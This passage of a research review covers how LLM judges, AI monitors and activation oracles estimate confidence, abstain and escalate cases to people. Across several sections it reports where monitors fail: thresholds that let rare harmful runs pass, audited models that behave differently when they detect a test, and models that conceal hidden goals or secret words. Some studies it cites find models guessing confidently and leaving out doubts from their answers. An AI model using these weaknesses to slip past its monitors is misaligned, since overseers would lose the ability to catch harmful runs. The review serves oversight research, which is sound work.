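| Summaries | 90% | 56% | 91% | 0% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 63% | 91% | 0% |
| Chatbot answers | 80% | 78% | 91% | 14% |

The cascade in the last row, which simulated only one annotator, cost about a fifth as much as sending everything to GPT-4. At the 85% target, simulating five annotators instead of one raised coverage from 61% to 63% and more than quadrupled the cost.

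The researchers also collected three to five human labels for each case to check whether the system abstained on cases that people find hard. On average, 82% of the labels matched the majority choice in cases where the system abstained, compared with 90% in the others. This difference is modest, and people mostly agreed even about the abstained cases, so many abstentions probably reflect the judge's limits rather than a question with several right answers.

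Fixed sequence testing works best if agreement with people rises steadily with confidence. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that, with GPT-4 as the judge, some bands of higher confidence had lower agreement than the bands below them, even with Simulated Annotators.

A dip like this does not in itself break the guarantee if the developer fixes the list of thresholds in advance. The test can select a bad threshold only if the strictest bad threshold on the list passes, and the upper bound limits the chance of that to 10%. The more likely problem is lost coverage, because the test stops at the dip and never reaches acceptable thresholds further down the list.

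Jin and colleagues therefore train a small neural network to produce the confidence score from the judge's answer probabilities under many different sets of examples. Training penalises the network whenever a verdict that people accepted fails to outscore a rejected one by a certain margin. A wide margin gives a stronger theoretical assurance that the ranking will hold on new cases, but noisy labels may make one impossible, so the training adjusts the margin as it goes. They report that the score met target agreement levels more often than the usual confidence scores, at competitive coverage.

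### A less cautious threshold

The upper bound makes *Trust or Escalate* reject many sound verdicts. SCOPE aims to accept more of them. Its confidence score, Bidirectional Preference Entropy, averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers. If the judge gives answer A a 90% probability of being better when A comes first but only 30% when A comes second, the average is 60%, so the judge picks A with little confidence. SCOPE then converts the average p into an entropy, −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is highest at 50% and falls towards zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. This conversion does not change which verdicts rank as most certain, so any improvement in the ranking comes from the averaging.

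To set the threshold, SCOPE sorts the calibration cases from most to least certain and looks for the largest group in which

(errors + 1) ÷ accepted verdicts ≤ the limit.

The extra 1 allows for one more error. Suppose a developer sets a limit of 20% and ranks 20 labelled comparisons from the one the judge was most certain about to the one it was least certain about. The judge was wrong on the 7th, 13th, 16th, 17th and 19th.

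| Verdicts accepted | Confidence of the last one | Errors so far | (Errors + 1) ÷ accepted | Within the 20% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 0 | 25% | No |
| 5 | 97% | 0 | 20% | Yes |
| 7 | 94% | 1 | 29% | No |
| 10 | 90% | 1 | 20% | Yes |
| 13 | 84% | 2 | 23% | No |
| 15 | 80% | 2 | 20% | Yes |
| 16 | 77% | 3 | 25% | No |
| 20 | 58% | 5 | 30% | No |

The largest group that passes has 15 verdicts, so the judge will accept new verdicts at 80% confidence or more and abstain on the rest. Under the rule in *Trust or Escalate*, the judge would accept no verdicts, because 2 errors in 15 give an upper bound of about 32% on the error rate.

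In tests with 1,000 calibration cases and a limit of 10%, SCOPE's average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9% for every judge and benchmark. The smallest judge gave verdicts on 25% of MT-Bench cases, and Llama-3.1-70B on 54%. On RewardBench, an easier set, the judges gave verdicts on 59% to 98% of cases. With a 5% limit, the smallest judge gave verdicts on only 2% of MT-Bench cases, and Llama on 7%.

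Because the average is so close to the limit, the error rate probably exceeded 10% in many individual splits. SCOPE guarantees only that the rate stays within the limit on average over calibration sets, whereas the guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* holds for at least 90% of them.

Even SCOPE's weaker guarantee does not hold in every case. Suppose a judge errs on 12% of comparisons regardless of its confidence, and the limit is 10%. Most calibration sets will show that no threshold works, but some will by chance contain few enough errors for one to pass. The judge then starts giving verdicts, and the error rate among them averages 12%. The published proof fails because one step treats the threshold as if the new case had helped to set it, when only the calibration cases did. In the experiments, error rates stayed within the limit on average, presumably because the judges' confidence scores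 helped predict their errors, a protection that an auditor with uninformative scores would lack.

These methods apply to a choice between two verdicts. For judges that give a rating, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng et al., 2025) uses similar statistics to put an interval around it. A judge might return "between 2 and 5" instead of 4, and readers can conclude little from a rating with a wide interval.

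### Looking for evidence before abstaining

A judge that lacks a fact can sometimes look it up. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a later paper by the researchers behind SCOPE, describes a system that does this when checking whether answers to factual questions are correct. The judge first relies on what it learned in training. If its confidence is below a first threshold, the system searches the web and the judge tries again with the top three results. If its confidence is then below a second threshold, the system abstains.

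Searching greatly increased coverage. With a 20% limit on errors, Qwen3-8B could judge 7% of answers to a set of real search queries from its own knowledge and 82% when it could search. On questions about obscure facts, a smaller judge went from 4% to 100%. The gains were smaller when the answers came from a stronger model. On the same search queries, Qwen3-8B went from 22% to 47%. Even with search, no judge covered more than 21% of any question set when the error limit was 5%.

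More evidence did not always help. The search lowered the judge's confidence in 14% to 29% of cases. Fetching nine results instead of three left coverage unchanged on three question sets and reduced it from 48% to 36% on the fourth.

The method's proof assumes that the developer fixes the two thresholds in advance. In practice, the system tries up to a million pairs on the same 1,000 labelled cases and keeps the passing pair with the highest coverage, which favours pairs that passed by luck. The researchers also report a more conservative version that corrects for this search. In the main experiments, the average error rate stayed within the limit even without the correction.

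For an AI monitor, the equivalent of a web search is fetching a missing log. The method would determine when the monitor tries this, but would give a reviewer little information afterwards. The judge must answer "True" or "False", using its best judgement if the search results are inconclusive. A separate rule then discards the verdict if the confidence is too low. A reviewer who receives the case does not learn whether the search found nothing or found contradictory pages.

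When a system passes a case to a person, the person's answer can improve the judge, but most methods discard it. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses each human answer to learn where the AI and people tend to differ, and applies this to similar cases. For example, if a reviewer corrects the AI's reading of a pedestrian at one junction, the system adjusts its verdicts at similar junctions. It also recalculates its threshold as it learns, and weights past cases differently because the ones people reviewed were not a random sample. Across four datasets in language, vision, driving and robotics, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews than the methods it was compared with.

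*Careful Judge*, however, limits the error rate across all decisions, including those made by people, and assumes that people are always right. If the AI decides 40% of cases and gets 20% of those wrong, the overall error rate is 8%. A reader who sees "8%" could easily trust the AI's own verdicts too much.

### What the guarantees leave out

A limit on the average error rate allows much higher rates in some groups of cases. Suppose a judge gives verdicts on 900 ordinary cases, with 5% wrong, and on 100 unusual ones, with half wrong. Its 95 errors in 1,000 verdicts are within a 10% limit. Zhang and colleagues note that escalating at a fixed threshold tends to widen such gaps between groups.

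This is a serious problem for monitoring because harmful runs are rare. If 2% of runs are harmful, a monitor that confidently labels every run harmless is wrong only 2% of the time, so it meets the 10% limit without abstaining or catching any harmful runs. A developer can use separate thresholds for the two verdicts. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, an example from a software library, does this with a judge that abstains between a lower and an upper score. The developer should then set the lower threshold based on the share of harmful runs that the monitor clears. To support a 10% limit on that share, the developer would need at least 22 labelled harmful runs, with the monitor clearing none of them.

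The guarantees also assume that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that nothing about a case would reveal which group it came from. Audits often break this assumption, since the model under audit is usually newer than the models that produced the calibration cases, and it may behave differently when it detects a test.

Small changes after calibration may have little effect. Jung and colleagues calibrated their cascade on answers from one group of chatbots and tested it on answers from others. The cascade still met its targets more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after three months, when many of the top results had changed, and the error rate stayed within the limit. They advise recalibrating after any change to the task, the judge or the model being judged.

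Larger failures do occur. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Gemma 4 31B grade two other models' answers to biology questions. The judge passed Qwen 2.5's correct answers 53 percentage points more often than incorrect ones. For Gemma 3's answers, the difference was only 18 points. A threshold based on Qwen 2.5's answers could badly mislead anyone who applied it to Gemma 3's.

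A judge can also agree with the labels and still be wrong. If it agrees with human raters on 90% of its verdicts, and the raters are wrong on 10% of the same cases, the judge could be wrong on anything from 0% to 20%. Coverage also depends on how the researchers define a correct answer. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a small language model decided whether each answer matched the reference, and one judge covered 56% of the search queries under a 15% error limit. When the researchers instead required the exact wording of the reference, coverage fell to zero because many sound verdicts now counted as errors.

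*Cherry-pick Override* points out that a confidence threshold cannot catch a high-confidence verdict that a judge gives when the evidence conflicts. The judge should abstain because of the conflict, but its confidence score does not reflect it. Calibration can show that such errors are common among confident verdicts, but it can reduce them only by making the judge abstain more often on every kind of case.

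### Correcting the total instead

Sometimes an oversight team needs only a rate, such as how often a model gives wrong answers or cheats on tests. It can then let the judge rule on every case and correct the total for the judge's known errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a formula from medical screening:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

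Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect answers that it fails. If these are 0.9 and 0.7 and the judge passes 60% of answers, the true share of correct answers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. This can be checked with 1,000 answers, 500 of them correct. The judge passes 450 of the correct answers and 150 of the incorrect ones, or 600 in total. With this judge, the raw pass rate is too high when the true share is below 75% and too low when it is above.

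The correction does not show which answers the judge got wrong, so it cannot help a reviewer decide whether to stop a particular run. It also needs human labels to measure sensitivity and specificity, and those labels may be more useful without the judge. With labels for 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the estimate in this example has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, however many answers the judge grades. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the judge, the margin would be about 7 points.

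When the true rate is 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must score about 85% on both to improve on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbots, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

When harmful behaviour is rare, a small error in the monitor's estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected rate. If a monitor has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 6% of runs, the corrected rate of harmful runs is about 1.2%. If its specificity is really 0.94, the corrected rate is zero. A developer would need thousands of labelled harmless runs to reliably distinguish a specificity of 0.95 from one of 0.94.

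The correction also assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on new cases as on labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that, unlike several rival methods, it still works if the share of correct answers changes. It fails if the judge grades one model more accurately than another, as happened in the biology test. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on that test, but the raw scores from the judge, Gemma 4 31B, put it about 12 points behind. A correction that used one set of labels for both models widened that gap to 22 points, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero.

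Using separate labels for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 35 points ahead. Another method that used separate labels, and that relies less on the judge when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but by about 14 points, nearly three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and making weaker claims when they are low or differ widely.

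## What models do when "unknown" is one of the answers

The threshold methods use a rule outside the judge to discard its low-confidence verdicts. A simpler design adds "unknown" to the judge's list of labels, which helps only if the judge picks it in the right cases.

### LLM raters and physicians on the same answers

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to auditing. It used 3,800 flashcards that German medical students revise from, each a sentence with one gap. Five language models filled the gaps, producing 19,000 answers. Ten physicians and nine LLMs then labelled answers "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain", using the flashcard's answer as a guide. Raters were to abstain only if they lacked the medical expertise to judge an answer confidently. All ten physicians rated a core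 of 200 questions, and two or three rated each of the others.

The physicians also rated how hard each question was. The table gives abstention rates for the easiest and hardest of four groups of questions. Agreement is the share of core answers on which a rater matched the physicians' majority, excluding abstentions. Each physician is compared with the other nine.

| Rater | Agreement | Abstained, easiest | Abstained, hardest | Abstained, all |
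|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median abstention) | 88% | 2.7% | 13.7% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84% | 0% | 0% | 0.05% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 82% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79% | 4.9% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
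| Gemma 3 4B | 69% | 5.3% | 7.5% | 6.4% |

The physicians abstained more often with each step up in difficulty, but most of the LLMs showed little or no increase. GPT-5 Nano was the clearest exception, but it abstained on only 11 of the 800 hardest answers. The two best LLM raters never abstained, and the two that abstained most were the worst raters.

Gemini 3 Flash was about as accurate as a physician, yet it disagreed with the physicians' majority on roughly 120 of the 979 core answers for which there was a majority. It gave each of those answers a definite label that looked like any other, so no physician would see these errors if a hospital or developer sent only the abstentions for review. Some of the errors were also systematic. Four of the five models that had filled the gaps rated their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than LLMs from other families did.

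The gap between physicians and LLMs may be partly an effect of the instructions. The prompt told the LLMs that they were medical experts but let them abstain only for lack of expertise. The LLMs also ran at low reasoning settings. A physician who could not judge an answer would probably also call the question hard, so abstention and difficulty are linked automatically. Philipp and colleagues add that the abstention rates do not show whether abstaining would have caught likely errors. An LLM that abstained on a random 10% of answers would have a rate closer to the physicians' in the table but would be no more useful to a reviewer.

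### Answering questions that have no answer

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 LLMs on more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively, mixed with ordinary ones. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog but doesn't state the dog's weight, which the dose depends on. Other questions rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. How often the models abstained ranged from almost always on one set of well-known mysteries to almost never on one set of medical questions. Larger Llama models did barely better than small ones.

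Training models to reason in writing before they answer made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models correctly abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. Correct abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. The researchers had removed necessary information from questions in those subjects, and the reasoning models often made up the missing facts. When the researchers let one of these models reason for longer, it solved more of the answerable problems, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

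The models often expressed doubts in their written reasoning that they left out of their final answers. An auditor that did this would give a definite verdict, and only someone who read its reasoning would learn that the evidence was thin. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers biases models towards confident answers, much as grading that rewards guessing does. A system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) describing when to abstain made models abstain more often without causing many needless abstentions. The tested models date from early 2025 or before.

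### Choosing "Unknown" on problems the model can solve

Models also make the opposite mistake, choosing "Unknown" when a question has a right answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models 1,000 logic problems, each with a conclusion that was either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" to the options "True" and "False", the models chose it 35% of the time, and overall accuracy fell by 20 percentage points. On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" had little effect.

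When "Cerulean" or "Triangular" replaced "Unknown" as an answer option, the models chose it almost as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

The researchers then repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, this time without the "unknown" option. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer these problems and that the prompt caused the abstentions.

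That conclusion seems too strong. A model that could solve a third of the problems and guessed on the rest would also get about 66% right. An error rate of 34% is also high enough that, by Chow's rule, a model should abstain on such problems whenever the penalty for abstaining is less than about a third of the penalty for an error. The paper's figures also show that the models abstained more on problems they were likely to get wrong. The last column below is calculated from the paper's accuracy and abstention rates.

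| Model | Problem set | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Abstained when offered "Unknown" | Accuracy on the problems it still answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78% | 42% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 62% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 77% | 39% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87% | 19% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84% | 22% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88% | 15% | 94% |

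On average, selective risk fell from about 21% to 9%, while coverage fell to 65%. An overseer might accept that tradeoff if they can review the undecided third of cases, but would otherwise lose many correct verdicts. GPT-5.4-nano would leave more than two thirds of the harder set undecided.

Some of the abstentions look like mistakes. The researchers used a second model to identify the conclusion of each piece of written reasoning. In 41% of the abstentions, the reasoning reached the right answer but the model still chose "Unknown". The second model made many errors, so this figure is rough. Together with the doubts that the models in *AbstentionBench* left out of their answers, it suggests that a reviewer should see an auditor's reasoning as well as its label. The effect was weaker in larger models, so it may matter less for the strongest auditors.

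### How often current models guess

Recent models still often guess when they do not know a fact. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a test of 6,000 factual questions from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Its main score deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it does not answer correctly. A model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 refusals has a rate of 30 in 40, or 75%.

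Artificial Analysis reported that when the test appeared in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less accurate. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its highest effort setting, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and was no less accurate (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

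However, a model can have a low rate without good judgement. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The rate also falls when a model declines questions it could have answered, because those refusals count among the questions it did not get right. Anyone choosing an auditor by this number should also check its accuracy. The test measures recall of facts, and a model that admits to not knowing a date may still guess about an ambiguous transcript.

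### Whether models can tell why they do not know

A reviewer also needs to know why a model answered "unknown". Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can give the reason. Each model could answer a question, return "Data Uncertain" if the question was ambiguous or lacked information, or return "Model Uncertain" if the question had one answer that the model could not work out. The model should respond to data uncertainty by asking for the missing details, and to model uncertainty by using a tool or getting help.

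The researchers gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. Some were hard factual questions, which the models had to answer without a web search, and some were olympiad mathematics problems. Others, such as school mathematics problems with a necessary number removed, had no single answer. If a model failed on a question that did have an answer, the right label was "Model Uncertain".

Each label gets an F1 score from 0 to 100, which is high only if the model uses the label in most of the cases that call for it and rarely in others. As a baseline, a program that always returned "Data Uncertain" would score 67 for that label and 0 for the other.

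| Model | Factual: "Data Uncertain" | Factual: "Model Uncertain" | Mathematics: "Data Uncertain" | Mathematics: "Model Uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Data Uncertain" | 67 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70 | 4 | 73 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72 | 29 | 58 | 71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73 | 53 | 70 | 85 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 68 | 41 | 68 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 67 | 82 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74 | 67 | 83 | 87 |

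Most of the scores near 70 for "Data Uncertain" are barely above what the one-label program would get, though Ren and colleagues consider them reasonable performance. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 did clearly better than the program on both labels. Accuracy did not reliably predict this skill, since Gemini 3 Flash answered the most questions correctly in both subjects but rarely recognised its own limits on factual questions.

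The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B solved slightly more mathematics problems than the ordinary version, but its score for recognising its own limits on these problems fell from 85 to 0. On factual questions, however, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score from 55 to 65. Ren and colleagues suggest the fall occurred because models trained to reason come to expect a solution, and so attribute the failure to the question when they don't find one. Ling and colleagues saw the same tendency when they asked models to explain their abstentions on solvable logic problems. The models called the problem unanswerable in 95% to 100% of cases.

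In an audit, this error would lead the reviewer to the wrong remedy. Suppose a monitor cannot follow deliberately obscure code and reports that evidence is missing. The reviewer might search for missing log entries even though the log is complete and a stronger model could have read the code.

Asking for a reason seems to have little effect on accuracy, since models were about as accurate when they had to choose between the two labels as when they could return a plain "I don't know". Training can help too. The researchers rewarded two small Qwen models for giving the right reason on rewritten mathematics problems, and both improved on factual questions as well, without becoming less accurate.

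### Cases with several right ratings

Neither label fits a case where the standard allows more than one verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), a later version of the paper by Guerdan and colleagues, calls this rating indeterminacy. If an auditor returned "unknown" here, the reader might look for evidence when someone instead needs to decide which reading of the standard applies.

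Such cases can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people label 100 texts as toxic or harmless. Only one label is reasonable for 60 of the texts, but either is reasonable for the other 40. The people have to pick one label for each text, and they call all 40 harmless. One judge labels the 60 clear texts correctly and calls the other 40 toxic, so it agrees with people 60% of the time. Another judge gets 15 of the clear texts wrong but calls the 40 harmless, so it agrees 85% of the time. A developer who goes by agreement would choose the second judge, even though it made 15 errors and the first made none.

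Guerdan and colleagues trace the problem to three choices in test design: whether raters give one label or every reasonable one, how the developer combines the raters' labels, and how the developer measures agreement. These choices can change both which judge the developer picks and what the developer concludes about the systems under test. In the example, letting raters mark both labels as reasonable would put the first judge ahead, with 100 acceptable verdicts against 85.

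Tests often leave out cases with no agreed answer, but an auditor in use has to deal with them. Philipp and colleagues, for example, excluded 374 of their 19,000 clinical answers from accuracy figures because the physicians reached no majority.

### "Indeterminate" as a verdict, and escalation as a decision

If a record does not settle a question, "indeterminate" is the correct verdict, and a human reviewer should reach it too. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a method for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs. The test case is an audit of patient records, in which an agent might have to establish whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent answers "yes", "no", "indeterminate: lack of data" or "indeterminate: medically ambiguous", and reports its confidence. Of the 750 cases, 123 lack the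 necessary data and 27 are medically ambiguous, so "indeterminate" is correct in a fifth of them.

Whether to escalate is a separate decision. In the main version of the method, a clinician reviews every verdict with a stated confidence below a threshold, whatever the verdict is. The researchers used half of the cases to find the threshold that met an overall accuracy target with the least review, and tested it on the other half. Overall accuracy covers both the unreviewed verdicts and those that a clinician settled. No clinicians took part, and the researchers assumed that a clinician would be right 90% of the time.

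The 16 AI systems returned one of the two indeterminate verdicts in roughly 15% to 25% of cases, which is close to the true share. In the German study, by contrast, most LLM raters hardly ever abstained. The studies used different tasks and models, but the label also meant something different in each. To abstain, the LLM raters in the German study had to admit that they lacked expertise, whereas the audit agents could attribute the problem to the record, which models seem more willing to do.

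The agents often chose "indeterminate" in the wrong cases, though, and their confidence only partly reflected this.

| Verdict | Share that were right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 86% | 89% |
| No | 66% | 89% |
| Indeterminate: lack of data | 54% | 84% |
| Indeterminate: medically ambiguous | 34% | 80% |

The systems' stated confidence was still somewhat informative. A correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the system, compared with at most 50% for the older judges in the SCOPE study. When confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones more reliably, fewer cases need human review. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but to reach an overall accuracy of 76%, the method sent 30% of Claude Sonnet 5's cases to a clinician and 39% of GPT-5.4's.

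Chatrath and colleagues compared this approach with a simpler policy that sends a clinician every indeterminate verdict, along with any "yes" or "no" below a confidence threshold. The simpler policy sent fewer cases to review, although they had expected it to waste reviews on indeterminate verdicts that were already right. Across 16 systems and 31 accuracy targets, it sent an average of 48.9% of cases to review, compared with 53.0% for the policy based on confidence alone.

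Reviews of indeterminate verdicts caught more errors because only 49% of these verdicts were right, compared with 76% of the definite ones. A clinician who checked 100 of each would find about 51 errors among the indeterminate verdicts and 24 among the definite ones.

Part of the difference between the two policies arose because some systems stated only a few distinct confidence values. Their thresholds could move only in large steps, which often meant more review than the target required. The researchers therefore also calculated the least review each policy needed to reach a given accuracy. To reach 80% accuracy, the simpler policy needed more review than the other for 10 of the 16 systems, but 2 percentage points less on average. To reach 85%, it needed more for 6 of 15 systems, but 5 points less on average.

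The simpler policy requires a minimum amount of review because every indeterminate verdict must be reviewed, whatever the threshold. With Claude Opus 5, reaching 80% accuracy required reviewing 19% of cases under the simpler policy but only 10% using confidence alone. Reaching 85% required reviewing 34% under the simpler policy and 38% using confidence alone. The simpler policy also works well only while indeterminate verdicts are unreliable. If an agent learned to use them correctly, clinicians would spend their time confirming them, and the policy includes no check that would reveal the change. Chatrath and colleagues expect a policy that uses both the verdict and the confidence to do better than one that uses either alone.

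The balance could be different in an audit of an AI agent. The clinicians in this model work from the same record as the agent, so when data is truly missing, they can only confirm that it is. A reviewer who can recover a missing log may turn an "indeterminate" into a definite verdict, so such cases are worth escalating even when the auditor is right.

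## Confidence in tools that investigate a model's hidden behaviour

LLM judges and monitors mostly work from text that a person could also read. Activation oracles and investigator agents look for things a model does not reveal in ordinary use, such as a goal it has learned to conceal. A reviewer has less to check these tools' answers against, so a reliable measure of confidence matters more.

### How an activation oracle produces an answer

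In the design that Karvonen and colleagues use, an activation oracle is a copy of the model it examines, plus a small set of extra weights that the researchers train for the task. It works in four steps:

1. The target model (the model under examination) processes a prompt, and the software records its activations at one layer, or stage of processing. This gives one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.
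2. The researchers write a separate prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, one placeholder for each recorded vector, and a question about the target model.
3. While the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each recorded vector to the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder. If v is the recorded vector and h is the oracle's own, the result is h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The scaling keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h.
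4. The oracle writes its answer one token at a time, as any chat model does.

An oracle's training explains why it answers even when the activations give it little information. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target's standing instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the tokens just before or after the recorded ones. Every example has a definite answer, so the oracle never practises replying that the activations do not contain the information. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, suspect that the questions about standing instructions make this worse. They think that activations often lack the details these questions ask for, in which case the training rewards guessing.

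Bauer and colleagues also found that oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. In one task, an oracle had to detect whether a model was telling a user what the user wanted to hear. It was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when a true case was paired with a false one, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability relative to "No" for the true case in 83% of pairs. An auditor who read only the oracle's answers would have learned almost nothing, although the probabilities behind them were informative.

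### Five ways to measure an oracle's confidence

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, tested whether any measure of confidence separates an oracle's right answers from its wrong ones. They used a guessing game with known answers. Each target model had learned to hint at one secret word without saying it, and the oracle had to name the word. Combining 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target and 3 questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The text never contained the word, so an oracle that received no activations could be right at most one time in 20. The four oracles, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, were right on 17% to 65% of samples, depending on the oracle and the method.

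The researchers compared five measures. Three resemble the scores used for LLM judges: a stated number from 0 to 100, the answer probability for the word that the oracle wrote, and agreement over samples, which is here the share of 20 answers that match the most common one. The other two give the oracle fixed options:

- Label probability: the oracle must describe its confidence with one of five labels, and the score is the probability it gives to "very high".
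- Forced choice: the software calculates the oracle's probability for each of the 20 possible words, scales these to add up to 100%, and picks the highest.

In one example, the target model was hiding the word "blue", and the oracle gave one right answer and one wrong one. Its stated confidence was 100% for both, but agreement across samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

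The table gives the range across the four oracles. As in the table for LLM judges, 50% in the last column means the confidence is uninformative.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) | Right answer ranks above a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 22% to 43% | 56 to 78 | 40% to 53% |
| Label probability | 22% to 43% | 7 to 43 | 64% to 81% |
| Answer probability | 22% to 43% | 4 to 26 | 67% to 91% |
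| Agreement over samples | 22% to 43% | 6 to 18 | 72% to 89% |
| Forced choice | 53% to 65% | 8 to 13 | 92% to 96% |

Stated confidence was useless for every oracle. One oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time but was right on 22% of samples, a calibration error of 78 points. Another stated higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right. Stated confidence was also useless for the LLM judges that Badshah and colleagues tested, but those judges were right more often, so they were less overconfident.

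The label probability shows that the oracles had some information about their own reliability, so the problem lies partly in what they wrote down. "Very high" was the most likely label on nearly every sample, so an auditor who read only the label would have seen almost no variation. But that label's probability tended to be higher when the answer was right.

Agreement over samples is the most dependable measure when the oracle answers freely, but it is not automatically a probability, because it depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much repeated answers vary. For one oracle, the calibration error was 61 points at a temperature of 0.3 and 4 points at 1.75. Agreement in eight of ten samples should therefore not be read as an 80% chance of being right until somebody has checked the setting against known cases. In tests by Torrielli and colleagues, five secret words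 with known answers were enough to choose a good temperature.

Calibrating on known secrets helps less when the new secret is of a different kind. The researchers fitted a correction to one oracle's answer probability on a random half of the samples, and the calibration error on the other half fell from 26 points to 2. When they fitted it on ten of the secret words and tested it on the other ten, the error fell only from 17 points to 13. An auditor who calibrates on known secrets and then looks for a new one should expect the smaller gain.

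### When the answer is not on the list

Forced choice was the most accurate method and had the most informative confidence, but it must return one of the 20 words and cannot answer "none of these". Its scaling can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose an oracle answering freely would write "secret" with a probability of 60%, "blue" with 2%, "gold" with 0.5% and the other 18 candidates with 0.5% in total. Forced choice counts only the candidates, which total 3%, so its confidence in "blue" is 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. It would calculate confidence the same way if the hidden word were not on the list. In the experiment the hidden word was always on the list, so the figures in the table do not cover that case.

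Forced choice removes a sign of failure that is visible in free answers. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing instead. An auditor with the list could treat these answers as "unknown". By the paper's figures, this would leave verdicts on 22% to 43% of samples, depending on the oracle, and at least 97% of those verdicts would be right. The same filter might return "unknown" when the hidden word was missing from the list, though this would need testing.

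The filter discards useful information if the list is complete. When a free answer named no listed word, forced choice identified the secret word 32% to 48% of the time. An auditor who used forced choice and kept only the most confident half of the answers would have been right at least 90% of the time on every oracle, and would have kept more answers than the filter did. Which method is better depends on how likely the list is to contain the answer.

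Someone looking for an unknown hidden goal usually has no list of candidates. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important for auditing. They suggest using confidence scores to decide which answers a person should check first, since the scores then need only rank the answers well.

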